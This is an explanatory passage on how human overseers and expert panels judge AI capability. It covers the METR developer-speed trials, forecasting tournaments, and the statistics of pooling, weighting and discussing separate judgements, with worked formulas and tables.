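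Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. If each can answer questions the other can't, a person and a model can do better together than either would alone, even if the person never notices the model's mistakes. The advantage disappears once the model can answer every question the person can. But the evidence for this explanation is indirect. Harder questions could have caused both the longer conversations and the wrong answers, and message counts were unrelated to accuracy on Bowman and colleagues' other task, which involved stories too long to read in the time allowed.

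### Developers' estimates of their own speed

People who use AI in their daily work might judge it better than crowd workers answering trivia. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested how well software developers could predict AI's effect on their own work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers brought 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then randomly decided whether they could use it. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

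After the trial, the developers estimated how much AI had changed the time they needed. Becker and colleagues also described the design to outside experts and offered them money for accurately predicting the result.

| Source | Change in time with AI | Time for a task that takes an hour without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 37 minutes |
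| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

The developers took longer with AI but believed they had been faster. The size of the slowdown is uncertain because so few people took part, but the whole confidence interval, from 2 to 39 per cent, indicates a slowdown. The figures for experts and developers are all averages, so they already pool individual judgements. The average forecast of 54 machine-learning experts was 57 percentage points off. Some of their individual errors presumably cancelled out, but a large shared error remained.

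The developers judged their tasks much better than they judged AI. The correlation between their forecasts for individual tasks and the actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it, so they had a good idea of which tasks would take longest. They could rank the tasks and still be wrong about the level, like the judges in the earlier table who were always 20 points too high.

Experience may have done little to correct the developers' optimism, because a developer who finishes a task with AI never learns how long it would have taken without it. Kelly and colleagues' participants, by contrast, saw their real score after every set and improved, though only up to a point. Becker and colleagues think the developers' optimism was probably also a cause of the slowdown. The developers could choose whether to use AI on each task, so they could have stopped if they had known it was slowing them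 down.

These estimates were about how AI affects someone's work, not how often it succeeds. A person could judge the AI correctly and still predict the wrong effect by underestimating how fast the developers were without help. Becker and colleagues found signs that this mattered. The slowdown was larger on the kinds of task developers knew well, and developers said AI did worse in large, complicated codebases. The researchers also estimate that AI sped up some developers, who may have been right about its effect on their own work.

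The result applies only to the tools of early 2025. In a follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for developers who returned from the first trial (with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and 4 per cent less for new recruits (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero.

METR thinks the true saving could be much larger, for reasons reproduced in Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and they may be the ones who gain most from it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and its timings were unreliable for developers who ran several AI agents at once. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR as saying that AI probably sped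 developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are "only very weak evidence" of how much.

In 2025, the developers believed that AI saved them 20 per cent of their time, which was wrong at the time. Their figure is close to METR's later estimate for those who returned, but only because the tools improved, not because the developers had been shown to be better judges. An organisation that checks its staff's estimates only once could easily mistake better tools for better judgement.

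METR has since surveyed people about how much AI increases their speed and the value of what they produce. When it published the survey in May, METR (2026) called surveys a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence and warned that respondents struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities accurately.

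## Pooling separate judgements and the limit set by shared error

If people who judge an AI system alone make mistakes, an organisation can ask several people to judge it separately and combine their answers. The oldest mathematical argument for doing so is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. In its simplest version, an odd number of judges vote on a question with one right and one wrong answer. Each judge has the same chance of being right, which is above one half, and they err independently, meaning that one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. The majority is then more likely to be right than a single judge, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of judges grows.

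Suppose each of the clinic's three reviewers independently judges 70 per cent of draft letters correctly. All three are right 34.3 per cent of the time (0.7³) and exactly two are right 44.1 per cent of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. With five such reviewers the majority would be right 83.7 per cent of the time, and with eleven, 92.2 per cent.

By the same arithmetic, majority voting lowers accuracy when each judge is more often wrong than right. If each reviewer catches only 40 per cent of the urgent letters that the tool has marked as routine, a majority vote of three reviewers catches 35 per cent of them and a vote of eleven about 25 per cent. A reviewer can judge 70 per cent of all letters correctly and still catch fewer than half of these, so voting can raise a team's overall accuracy while making it worse on the letters that matter most.

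### What averaging cancels and what it leaves

A capability judgement is usually a number, so the natural way to pool several is to average them. How much this helps depends on how much of the judges' error they have in common. Write judge i's error as

eᵢ = b + uᵢ

where b is the bias, the amount by which judges of this kind are too high or too low on average across the systems they assess, and uᵢ is the rest of the error, which averages zero. Assume that every uᵢ has the same variance σ² and that every pair has the same correlation ρ. When n judges average their estimates, the result is off by b plus the average of the uᵢ. Its expected square is b² plus the variance of that average. To find the variance, add the n individual variances (σ² each) to the n(n − 1) covariances between different judges (ρσ² each), and divide by n²:

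expected squared error = b² + [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = b² + σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Adding judges reduces only the part of the error that is divided by n. It does not reduce the bias or the correlated part of the variance, ρσ².

Suppose judges overestimate AI systems by an average of 15 points, and their remaining errors have a standard deviation of 12 points and a correlation (ρ) of 0.5. The typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) is 19.2 points for one judge and 17.9 for the average of three, and it approaches 17.2 as more judges are added. The table also gives the typical error without the bias, without the correlation and without either.

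| Judges | Bias 15, ρ = 0.5 | Bias 15, ρ = 0 | No bias, ρ = 0.5 | No bias, ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.2 | 19.2 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 17.9 | 16.5 | 9.8 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 17.4 | 15.5 | 8.9 | 3.8 |
| No limit | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.5 | 0 |

The last column shows the case people usually have in mind when they say that several heads are better than one. Three judges cut the typical error from 12 points to 6.9, and enough judges would remove it. In the other columns, three judges achieve nearly two-thirds of the improvement that pooling can bring. With ρ at 0.5 and no bias, a thousand judges are no better than two whose errors are unrelated.

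Bias and correlated error are both shared, but an organisation that knows its staff's bias can subtract it from their next estimate. Correlated error changes from one system to the next. It might be +10 for a system that gave an impressive demonstration and −8 for one that failed on its first day, and nobody knows its direction until somebody measures the system.

The judges' answers show neither, because the spread between them reflects only what they don't share. In the example, answers for a single system would have a standard deviation of about 8.5 points around their average. If ρ rose to 0.9, the spread would shrink to 3.8 points and the judges would seem to have converged on the answer, even though the typical error of a large panel would rise from 17.2 to 18.8 points.

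### How judges who never confer come to share an error

Discussion can make overseers' errors more alike, but so can anything else they share, such as a demonstration. Suppose a system succeeds on 60 per cent of tasks, and three overseers each watch it attempt 20. If they watch different tasks, their average is based on 60 attempts and has a standard error of about 6 points. If they all watch the same 20, the standard error is about 11 points, no better than one overseer's estimate, because an unlucky selection skews all three estimates equally. A vendor who picks the tasks for their good results adds a bias as well. Giving each overseer different tasks removes this source of correlation without requiring any of them to watch more.

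News can have a similar effect. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people predicted what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. One question concerned FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2 per cent to about 25 per cent. The median forecast was about 30 per cent below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10 per cent above it afterwards.

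The survey itself was another source of shared error. It gave all respondents a combined annualised revenue of $4.7 billion for three AI companies, using a figure for OpenAI that was several months old. Epoch AI estimates that the up-to-date total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion, so the old figure explains just part of the miss and the rest came from growth that hardly anyone expected.

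Overseers may also be influenced by the same output from the AI system. In Recchia and colleagues' study of people checking GPT-4's answers, participants who had seen the answers ended up with much more similar scores than the ten who hadn't. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, tested what happens to teams when such a shared cue is wrong. Seventeen people viewed a virtual landscape from a drone and decided whether each object was a target, while an AI assistant coloured a marker red or blue to show its verdict. One version of the assistant answered instantly, and the other was slower but more accurate overall. The researchers then simulated teams by combining the participants' recorded answers, with weights based on reaction time.

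When the fast assistant was wrong, individuals were right 50.2 per cent of the time, and simulated teams of eight reached only 74.1 per cent. When the slow one was wrong, individuals scored 61.1 per cent and teams of eight reached 100 per cent. Baker and colleagues attribute the difference to shared error. They argue that people followed the instant cue by reflex and so made the same mistakes, whereas the delay gave them time to form their own view. This is plausible, but individual accuracy also differed between the two cases, and under Condorcet's theorem a team's accuracy depends heavily on that of its members. A simple majority of eight independent people, with ties settled at random, would be right about 50 per cent of the time in the first case and 73 per cent in the second. Both simulated teams did much better than this, so the weights or large differences between participants must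 have mattered too, and we can't tell from the experiment how much of the gap came from shared error.

AI models added to a panel of human judges can bring shared errors of their own. Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, compared people and language models on news headlines, some genuine and some altered by swapping one demographic group for another. They measured the similarity of the judges' errors with a statistic that is 0 when errors are unrelated and 1 when they coincide as far as possible. It averaged 0.39 for groups of people and 0.86 for groups of models. Majority voting raised people's accuracy from 55 to 61.1 per cent and the models' from 61 to 65.2 per cent.

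Only a minority of the models showed a clear gender bias individually, but their average was significantly biased. The formula predicts this, because averaging removes the noise that had hidden the bias but leaves the bias. Adding randomly chosen people to a group of strong models made the group more accurate, even though the people were individually less accurate than the models, because they made different mistakes.

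### What expert panels expected of AI

These experiments concern single answers. Expert forecasts of AI performance are closer to capability judgements, because the forecaster predicts a score that can later be compared with the measured one. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate prediction, answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants went through a four-stage process that encouraged them to share persuasive reasons, so their final forecasts were not fully separate judgements.

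By mid-2025, as *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports, 38 questions had known answers. Four of them concerned the results of AI systems on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

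| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

An event with a probability of 9 per cent sometimes happens, so no single row proves that a group was wrong. The four outcomes together may be little more than one large surprise, because faster progress in AI would raise all four scores, and anyone who underestimated the pace of progress would have made the same mistake four times. If the outcomes were unrelated, the chance of seeing all four would be about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 on the experts'.

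The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The panel shared an error in each field, underestimating progress in AI and overestimating it in green technology, so adjusting all its forecasts in the same direction wouldn't correct them.

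Forecasters in earlier contests also underestimated AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews the contests that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, ran from 2021 to 2023. Actual performance on tests such as MATH fell in "the far right tail" of the distributions that experts and superforecasters predicted. A group of superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

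FRI now surveys a standing group of experts and superforecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, about AI every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that roughly half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even when members disagree this much, their forecasts can still err in the same direction.

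In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked the panel what the best AI system would score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026. The test uses programming contest problems and continually adds new ones, so that models are less likely to have seen them in training. When *LiveCodeBench Pro* introduced the test, the best model without external tools had solved none of the hard problems. The median expert forecast 14 per cent for the end of 2026 and 33 per cent for the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. FRI says later problem sets may be harder, but the final answer for 2026 can no longer be below 33 per cent.

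According to a reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's post, the set contained only 15 hard problems. If that is right, GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while the median expert expected about two. A score of one-third on 15 problems has a standard error of about 12 points, so luck in the choice of problems could explain a good part of the 19-point gap. The forecast was probably still too low, because GPT-5.2 passed it five years early.

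The panel's next estimate of this kind also looks low, although the result isn't final. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked for forecasts of METR's 80 per cent time horizon, the length of software task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that an AI system completes four times out of five. The horizon then stood at 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, according to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That was already above the public's median, and with more than seven months of the year left, the horizon could still pass the other two.

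The survey that Epoch AI described went much better:

| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

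The median was nearly exact on two tests, too high on one and too low on two. Participants could also add ranges that they were 80 per cent sure would contain the result. The ranges did so between 70 and 87 per cent of the time on the five tests, which is respectable calibration, but only 58 per cent for company revenue.

The number of forecasters may not explain their accuracy, since a much smaller sample of the same people would probably have had much the same median. Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior people in AI, recruited through a newsletter and social media, half of whom expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. They expected this sooner than the tournament's participants did, and their outlook happened to suit a year of fast progress. In a slow year, the same outlook might have made all their forecasts too high. On Cybench, their written reasons suggest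 a shared mistake, as many thought that companies would hesitate to publish high scores in computer security.

Forecasting differs from judging an existing system. A forecaster has to guess how quickly research will advance and how much companies will invest, so even one who understands today's systems perfectly can be wrong about next year's. One unexpected model can make a whole panel wrong at once. Overseers can try the system out, which ought to reduce their shared error. But overseers in one organisation usually have similar training and see the same system do the same work, whereas panels like FRI's recruit people from many fields. The forecasts therefore show that a large pool of well-informed people can be wrong in the same direction, but not how large an overseeing team's shared error would be.

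### The median against its own panel

A median can be badly wrong and still be more accurate than most of the answers behind it. On any single question, it is always at least as accurate as half of the panel. If the truth is above the median, everyone who answered at or below the median is at least as far off. How many of the others beat it depends on where the truth lies. If the truth is higher than every answer, everyone above the median beats it, and pooling gives the organisation only the accuracy of a middling member. On LiveCodeBench Pro, any expert who said between 14 and 52 per cent came closer than the median to the true figure of 33.

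Over many questions the median can do much better, if different people are on the right side each time. This fits the tournament's results, in which the median was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters across the 38 questions. If members' scores followed a bell curve, the median would have beaten roughly five in six of them. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that the median beat a simple rule that extended existing trends, and only weak evidence that it beat a forecast of no change. This is partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

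That gain is for all subjects combined, and it may have been smaller for AI alone. The experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters on all four AI outcomes, which suggests that the same people tended to be closer to the actual outcome each time. Members who are always on the right side of the median will consistently beat it, so an organisation that could identify them beforehand would benefit from giving their judgements more weight.

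### Weighting judges by their record

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed the best-known way to do this at Delft University of Technology. The organiser first asks the judges questions to which only the organiser knows the answers. For each question, a judge gives a low, a middle and a high figure, which in the judge's view the truth has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance, respectively, of falling below. If the judge is calibrated, then over 20 questions the truth should fall below the low figure about once, between the low and middle figures about nine times, between the middle and high figures about nine times and above the high figure about once.

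Cooke's method scores calibration as the probability that a perfectly calibrated judge's counts would differ from this pattern by at least as much as the actual judge's counts do. A judge with counts of 2, 8, 9 and 1 scores 0.83. A judge with counts of 0, 2, 6 and 12 scores less than one in a billion, because the truth fell above the high figure far too often. A second score rewards narrow ranges, since a judge who always answers "between 0 and 100 per cent" is never wrong but provides no information. The judge's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a threshold. The organiser then uses the weights to average the judges' answers to the question that matters.

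Overseers of AI systems should find it unusually easy to produce good test questions. An organisation can measure a system's success rate on several kinds of task, withhold the results from the judges and ask them to estimate the rates. Of the four imaginary judges compared earlier, D, who was accurate, would score better on this test than the other three, whose estimates agreed but were all too high.

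Without D on the panel, reweighting the other three judges would hardly help, because they all lean the same way. The test would still reveal this lean, so the organiser could subtract it. Doing so reduces the bias b in the formula but not the errors that judges share about one particular new system. The correction also works only if the test resembles the real question. A correction based on the tournament's climate forecasts would have made its AI forecasts worse, and one based on last year's system may not suit this year's.

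Abels and Lenaerts provide some evidence for weighting, although they used a different method. Their procedure learned which members did well on each kind of headline and gave those members more weight on that kind. It consistently beat simple averaging. In groups that included people, it also reduced bias until it was no longer statistically significant. In groups made up only of language models, bias shrank but remained, because there were too few unbiased members to give more weight to.

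### Collecting human and AI judgements separately

Weighting needs a record of past answers. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, test a procedure that doesn't, the hybrid confirmation tree (HCT). It has three steps:

1. A person and an AI system each judge the case without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without AI advice, and settles it.

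This amounts to a majority vote of two people and a machine in which the second person votes only when it can make a difference. If people are right with probability h, the AI with probability a, and all of them err independently, the accuracy is

accuracy of HCT = ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah

If people are right on 70 per cent of cases, the AI is right on 80 per cent, and their errors are unrelated, then the first person and the AI are both right on 56 per cent of cases. On another 9.8 per cent, only the first person is right and the second person sides with them. On a further 16.8 per cent, only the AI is right and the second person sides with it. The procedure therefore gives the right answer on 82.6 per cent of cases, more than either people or the AI alone.

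Berger and colleagues compared HCT with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. They used ten datasets from earlier experiments, with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people on skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfake videos, news headlines, online reviews and the risk of rearrest. They simulated HCT by taking the judgements that people had made without AI advice, forming every possible pair of people for each case and calculating what HCT would have decided.

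HCT was more accurate on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, though on four of them the interval included zero. When the researchers pooled the datasets, the gain was 4.45 points (interval 3.7 to 5.3). The second person had to step in on 20 to 49 per cent of cases, so the extra accuracy requires more staff time.

HCT's advantage came from cases where a person and the AI disagreed, which were about a third of the total. When the AI was right in these cases, people who received its advice adopted it only 34 per cent of the time, whereas the second person in HCT independently sided with the AI 71 per cent of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who received its advice kept their own correct answer 80 per cent of the time, but the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47 per cent of the time. HCT was therefore about 10 points more accurate than the advice arrangement on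 cases the AI got right and about 12 points less accurate on those it got wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time.

An organisation that mainly wants its overseers to catch the AI's mistakes might reasonably prefer to give them the AI's advice, even though that arrangement lost to HCT. It should also compare both arrangements with using the AI alone. In 100 typical cases, people and the AI disagreed on 34, and the AI was right in 21 of those and wrong in 13. On the rates above, HCT would settle about 21 of the 34 correctly and people with advice 17 or 18, but accepting the AI's answer every time would also get 21. These are rounded averages, and the balance varied between datasets. On hotel reviews, the AI detected fakes with 87 per cent accuracy and people did little better than guess. The formula gives HCT an accuracy of just under 70 per cent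 there, far below the AI alone. Three versions of the advice arrangement that included explanations or a statement of the AI's accuracy also beat HCT on that dataset.

The tiebreaker's ability matters a great deal. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, replacing AI advice with HCT and a strong tiebreaker gained weak judges 17 points and strong judges 5.6 points. With a weak tiebreaker, everyone did slightly worse than with advice. Berger and colleagues suggest giving the role to senior staff, who would then spend time only on contested cases. In a real clinic, though, a senior doctor would know that every case she received was contested. The people in these datasets didn't know this, so she might judge the cases differently than they did.

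Keeping the judgements separate doesn't make their errors independent. The second person, whom the AI had not influenced, was right 71 per cent of the time when the AI was right but only 47 per cent when it was wrong, probably because some cases mislead both people and machines. A harmless mole, for example, can look like a cancer to any person or AI that relies on its appearance. The first person and the AI gave the same wrong answer in about 10 of every 100 cases, compared with about 7 if their errors had been unrelated, and HCT accepts those answers without calling anyone else.

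The ten datasets measure the accuracy of decisions about individual cases, not of capability judgements. To apply the same principle to capability, each overseer would write down an estimate of the system's success rate before seeing a colleague's estimate or the system's own account of its performance. That would keep the AI's persuasive output from adding to the overseers' shared error, but it would not remove any error caused by a demonstration they had all watched earlier.

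## What communication between overseers changes

Overseers who write down their estimates separately can't pass on either errors or knowledge to one another. If a clinic nurse has watched a referral tool mishandle urgent letters all month, the doctor and the administrator will judge it better once she tells them. If she is only repeating a rumour, all three may make the same mistake. Most research on this involves simple questions with a right answer, such as which of two pictures contained a target, and very little of it involves estimating an AI system's capability.

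### Sharing confidence

In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed pairs of people two very brief displays, each with six striped patches. One patch in one display had slightly higher contrast than the others, and each person said alone which display it was in. If their answers differed, they talked until they agreed. The researchers measured sensitivity, meaning how steeply a person's answers change as the difference in contrast grows. A more sensitive person can answer reliably when the difference is smaller.

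A pair's maximum sensitivity depends on what the two people tell each other. Bahrami and colleagues compared four possibilities. In the table, s₁ and s₂ are the two people's sensitivities, and the last two columns show the pair's sensitivity when the better member's is 1.

| What the partners pass on | Pair's sensitivity | Partner at 0.8 | Partner at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only their answers; they toss a coin if they differ | (s₁ + s₂)/2 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
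| Only their answers, but they learn who is better and follow that person | the larger of s₁ and s₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| How confident each of them is this time | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 | 1.27 | 0.92 |
| What each of them saw and how precisely | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 1.28 | 1.04 |

To derive the formula for sharing confidence, suppose the true difference in contrast is D, and person i perceives D plus random noise with a standard deviation of σᵢ. Less noise means more sensitivity, so let person i's sensitivity be sᵢ = 1/σᵢ. A person's confidence is the difference they perceive divided by their σᵢ, so it averages sᵢD and has a standard deviation of 1. The pair adds the two confidences, which have opposite signs if the answers differ, and goes by the sign of the total. If the two people's noise is unrelated, the total averages (s₁ + s₂)D and has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. Its standard deviation is therefore √2,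 and the pair's sensitivity is (s₁ + s₂)/√2.

The pair therefore beats its better member only if (s₁ + s₂)/√2 is larger than s₁, which means the weaker member's sensitivity must be more than √2 − 1, or about 41 per cent, of the better member's. Suppose the better member is right 84 per cent of the time at a given difference in contrast. A partner with 80 per cent of the better member's sensitivity is right 79 per cent of the time, and the two together are right 90 per cent of the time. A partner with 30 per cent of that sensitivity is right 62 per cent of the time, and the two together are right 82 per cent of the time, so the better member would do better alone. The pair does worse because it gives both members' confidence the same weight, although the weaker member's is just as noisy and contains less information. If they knew how much less to rely on the weaker member, they could reach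 85 per cent.

Real pairs behaved much as this formula predicts. In the first experiment, 15 pairs with similar abilities did significantly better than their better member alone. In the second, the researchers added noise to the displays of one or both members of 11 pairs. Pairs still gained when both members had the same amount of noise, but not reliably when only one had it. When one member had less than about 40 per cent of the other's sensitivity, most pairs did worse than the better member alone. The participants didn't know about the noise, so they had no reason to discount what a partner with a noisier display told them. Clinic staff who know that a colleague started last week may do better than the formula predicts.

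Two more experiments tested conversation and feedback separately. In one, 14 pairs learned the right answer after every trial but could exchange only their choices, and they did no better than their better member alone. In the other, 11 pairs could talk but never learned the right answers, and they did do better than their better member. This is encouraging for overseers, who often never find out whether an output was right. It also helps if colleagues mean the same thing by "fairly sure". *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (2026) cites a study in which pairs gained more accuracy when their ways of expressing confidence grew more alike.

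The formula also assumes that the two people's errors are unrelated. If they have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total is 2(1 + ρ) instead of 2, and the pair's sensitivity becomes

(s₁ + s₂) / √(2(1 + ρ))

Two equally sensitive people gain 41 per cent in sensitivity by sharing confidence when their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), but only 15 per cent when ρ is 0.5 and nothing when it is 1. At 0.5, the weaker member needs at least 73 per cent of the better one's sensitivity for the pair to do better than its better member alone. Reviewers who have all read the same AI summary of a patient's notes have less to gain from comparing their confidence, because the summary can lead them to the same mistakes.

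### When most people are wrong

In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) tested whether people need to talk to get this benefit. Thirty-eight people did Bahrami and colleagues' task alone and rated their confidence in each answer. Koriat matched them into 19 pairs on paper and, for each trial, took the answer of the more confident member, after adjusting for differences in how confident people generally are. These answers were right 69.9 per cent of the time, compared with 67.8 per cent for the better member of each pair. Adding a third person raised the figure to 71.9 per cent.

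The method works as long as people are more confident when they are right, and on most questions they are. But Koriat argues that confidence actually depends on how common an answer is. People asked the same question draw on much the same clues, and they feel sure when the clues that come to mind all point to one answer. Those clues usually point to the right answer, so the more confident of two people is more likely to be right about whether the capital of Norway is Oslo or Copenhagen. But if the question is whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, the more confident person is more likely to be wrong.

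Koriat checked this with questions about which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger, including many that most people get wrong. On the questions that most people got right, taking the more confident answer gave 85.9 per cent correct, compared with 82.5 per cent for the better member. On the others, it gave 19.9 per cent, compared with 26.6 per cent for the better member and 25.2 per cent for the worse one. Taking the less confident answer worked best on those questions, with 31.9 per cent correct, but a team can't use this policy unless it already knows which questions are misleading.

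Discussion can raise accuracy on some questions and lower it on others, even though disagreement gives people a reason to look again. In *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2015), Koriat had 40 pairs of students compare 16 pairs of irregular lines, first alone and then together. Half of the items were ones that most people get wrong. Overall accuracy was almost the same alone (57.7 per cent) and together (57.2 per cent), because discussion raised accuracy on the items that most people got right and lowered it on the rest.

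Confidence rose on both kinds of item. When a pair agreed on a wrong answer to a misleading item, their average confidence in it rose from 72 per cent before they talked to 80 per cent afterwards. An experiment with another 40 pairs and true-or-false geography questions showed the same pattern. Many people believe, for example, that Lima is west of Miami, when it is slightly east. Koriat chose the misleading items on purpose, and they would probably be rarer in ordinary work, so discussion could easily do more good than harm overall. Like voting, discussion would do harm when most reviewers make the same mistake, such as reading an urgent letter as routine, but it is also likely to leave them more certain of that mistake.

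Koriat discusses an important exception, found in experiments by Trouche and colleagues in which people solved reasoning problems in groups. Someone with the right answer tended to win the others over, even when the others had been more confident, because the right answer came with an argument they could follow. This requires a member who has the answer and can demonstrate it, and colleagues who know enough to recognise that it is right.

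Some oversight work meets these conditions. A doctor who notices that a draft omits a suspicious lump can point to the line in the patient's notes, and her colleagues will see that she is right. A capability judgement is harder to demonstrate. If the doctor thinks the tool gets 70 per cent of urgent letters right and the nurse thinks 90, neither can prove their figure by arguing. Until somebody checks a sample of letters, the more confident of the two may prevail. In Koriat's experiments, the joint answer was the more confident person's in 58 per cent of disagreements about lines and 65 per cent of those about geography, excluding ties.

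### Learning about a system from a colleague

Overseers also tell each other how a system has been performing, which turns one person's direct experience into another's indirect experience. *TIP* (2023) proposes the Trust Inference and Propagation model, which describes this mathematically for teams of several people and several robots. *Enabling Team of Teams* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) gives a longer version with proofs.

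The model treats a person's trust in a robot as a number between 0 and 1 drawn from a Beta distribution, a bell-like or skewed curve whose shape depends on two quantities, α and β. These act as running totals of good and bad experience. Expected trust is α/(α + β), and the larger the totals, the less any new experience changes it. After working with the robot directly, the person updates the totals like this:

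new α = α + s·p

new β = β + f·(1 − p)

Here p is the share of the work that the robot got right, and s and f are the weights this person gives to success and failure. Suppose an overseer starts with α = 6 and β = 4, so that expected trust is 0.6, and gives success and failure a weight of 5 each. If the robot then gets 80 per cent of the work right, α becomes 6 + 5 × 0.8 = 10, β becomes 4 + 5 × 0.2 = 5, and trust rises to 10/15, or about 0.67.

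If the overseer instead hears how much a colleague trusts the robot, the update depends on the gap between the colleague's trust, t′, and the overseer's own, t:

new α = α + ŝ·w·(t′ − t) if the colleague trusts the robot more

new β = β + f̂·w·(t − t′) if the colleague trusts it less

Here w is how much the overseer trusts the colleague, and ŝ and f̂ are the weights given to good and bad reports. With the same starting totals, w = 0.8 and both weights at 10, a colleague who reports trust of 0.85 adds 10 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 2 to α, and the overseer's trust rises to 8/12, again about 0.67. A report of 0.35 adds 2 to β, and trust falls to 6/12, or 0.5. A report of 0.6 adds nothing.

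To test the model, the researchers had 15 pairs of people search for threats with two drones over 15 sessions, with a team bonus. One drone was 90 per cent accurate and the other 60 per cent. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error in the model's predictions of participants' trust ratings was 0.057 for one drone and 0.082 for the other, according to *TIP*. When the model left out what people heard from their partners, the errors were 0.085 and 0.107, so including it reduced the error by about a third for one drone and a quarter for the other.

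This is reasonable evidence that people's trust responds to what their colleagues report. But the full model has six adjustable quantities for each person and drone, two more than a version with direct experience only, and extra quantities improve the fit to the same data even if they mean little. The errors also measure only how well the model predicted the trust participants reported. They don't show whether a participant's trust in the more accurate drone approached 0.9, or whether communication brought it any closer, because a model could predict trust perfectly in a team that was badly mistaken about both drones.

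In *Direct and Indirect Communication in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021) had 18 people work in pairs to direct nine robots. They concluded that combining conversation with a shared display of each other's actions was best for awareness, trust and workload. The study has a similar limitation, because it didn't measure whether the operators became better at judging what the robots could do.

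The mathematics of the trust model helps to show how people could talk constantly and stay wrong. Guo, Yang and Shi prove that if a robot has a constant success rate r and a person learns about it only by direct experience, the person's trust settles at

s·r / (s·r + f·(1 − r))

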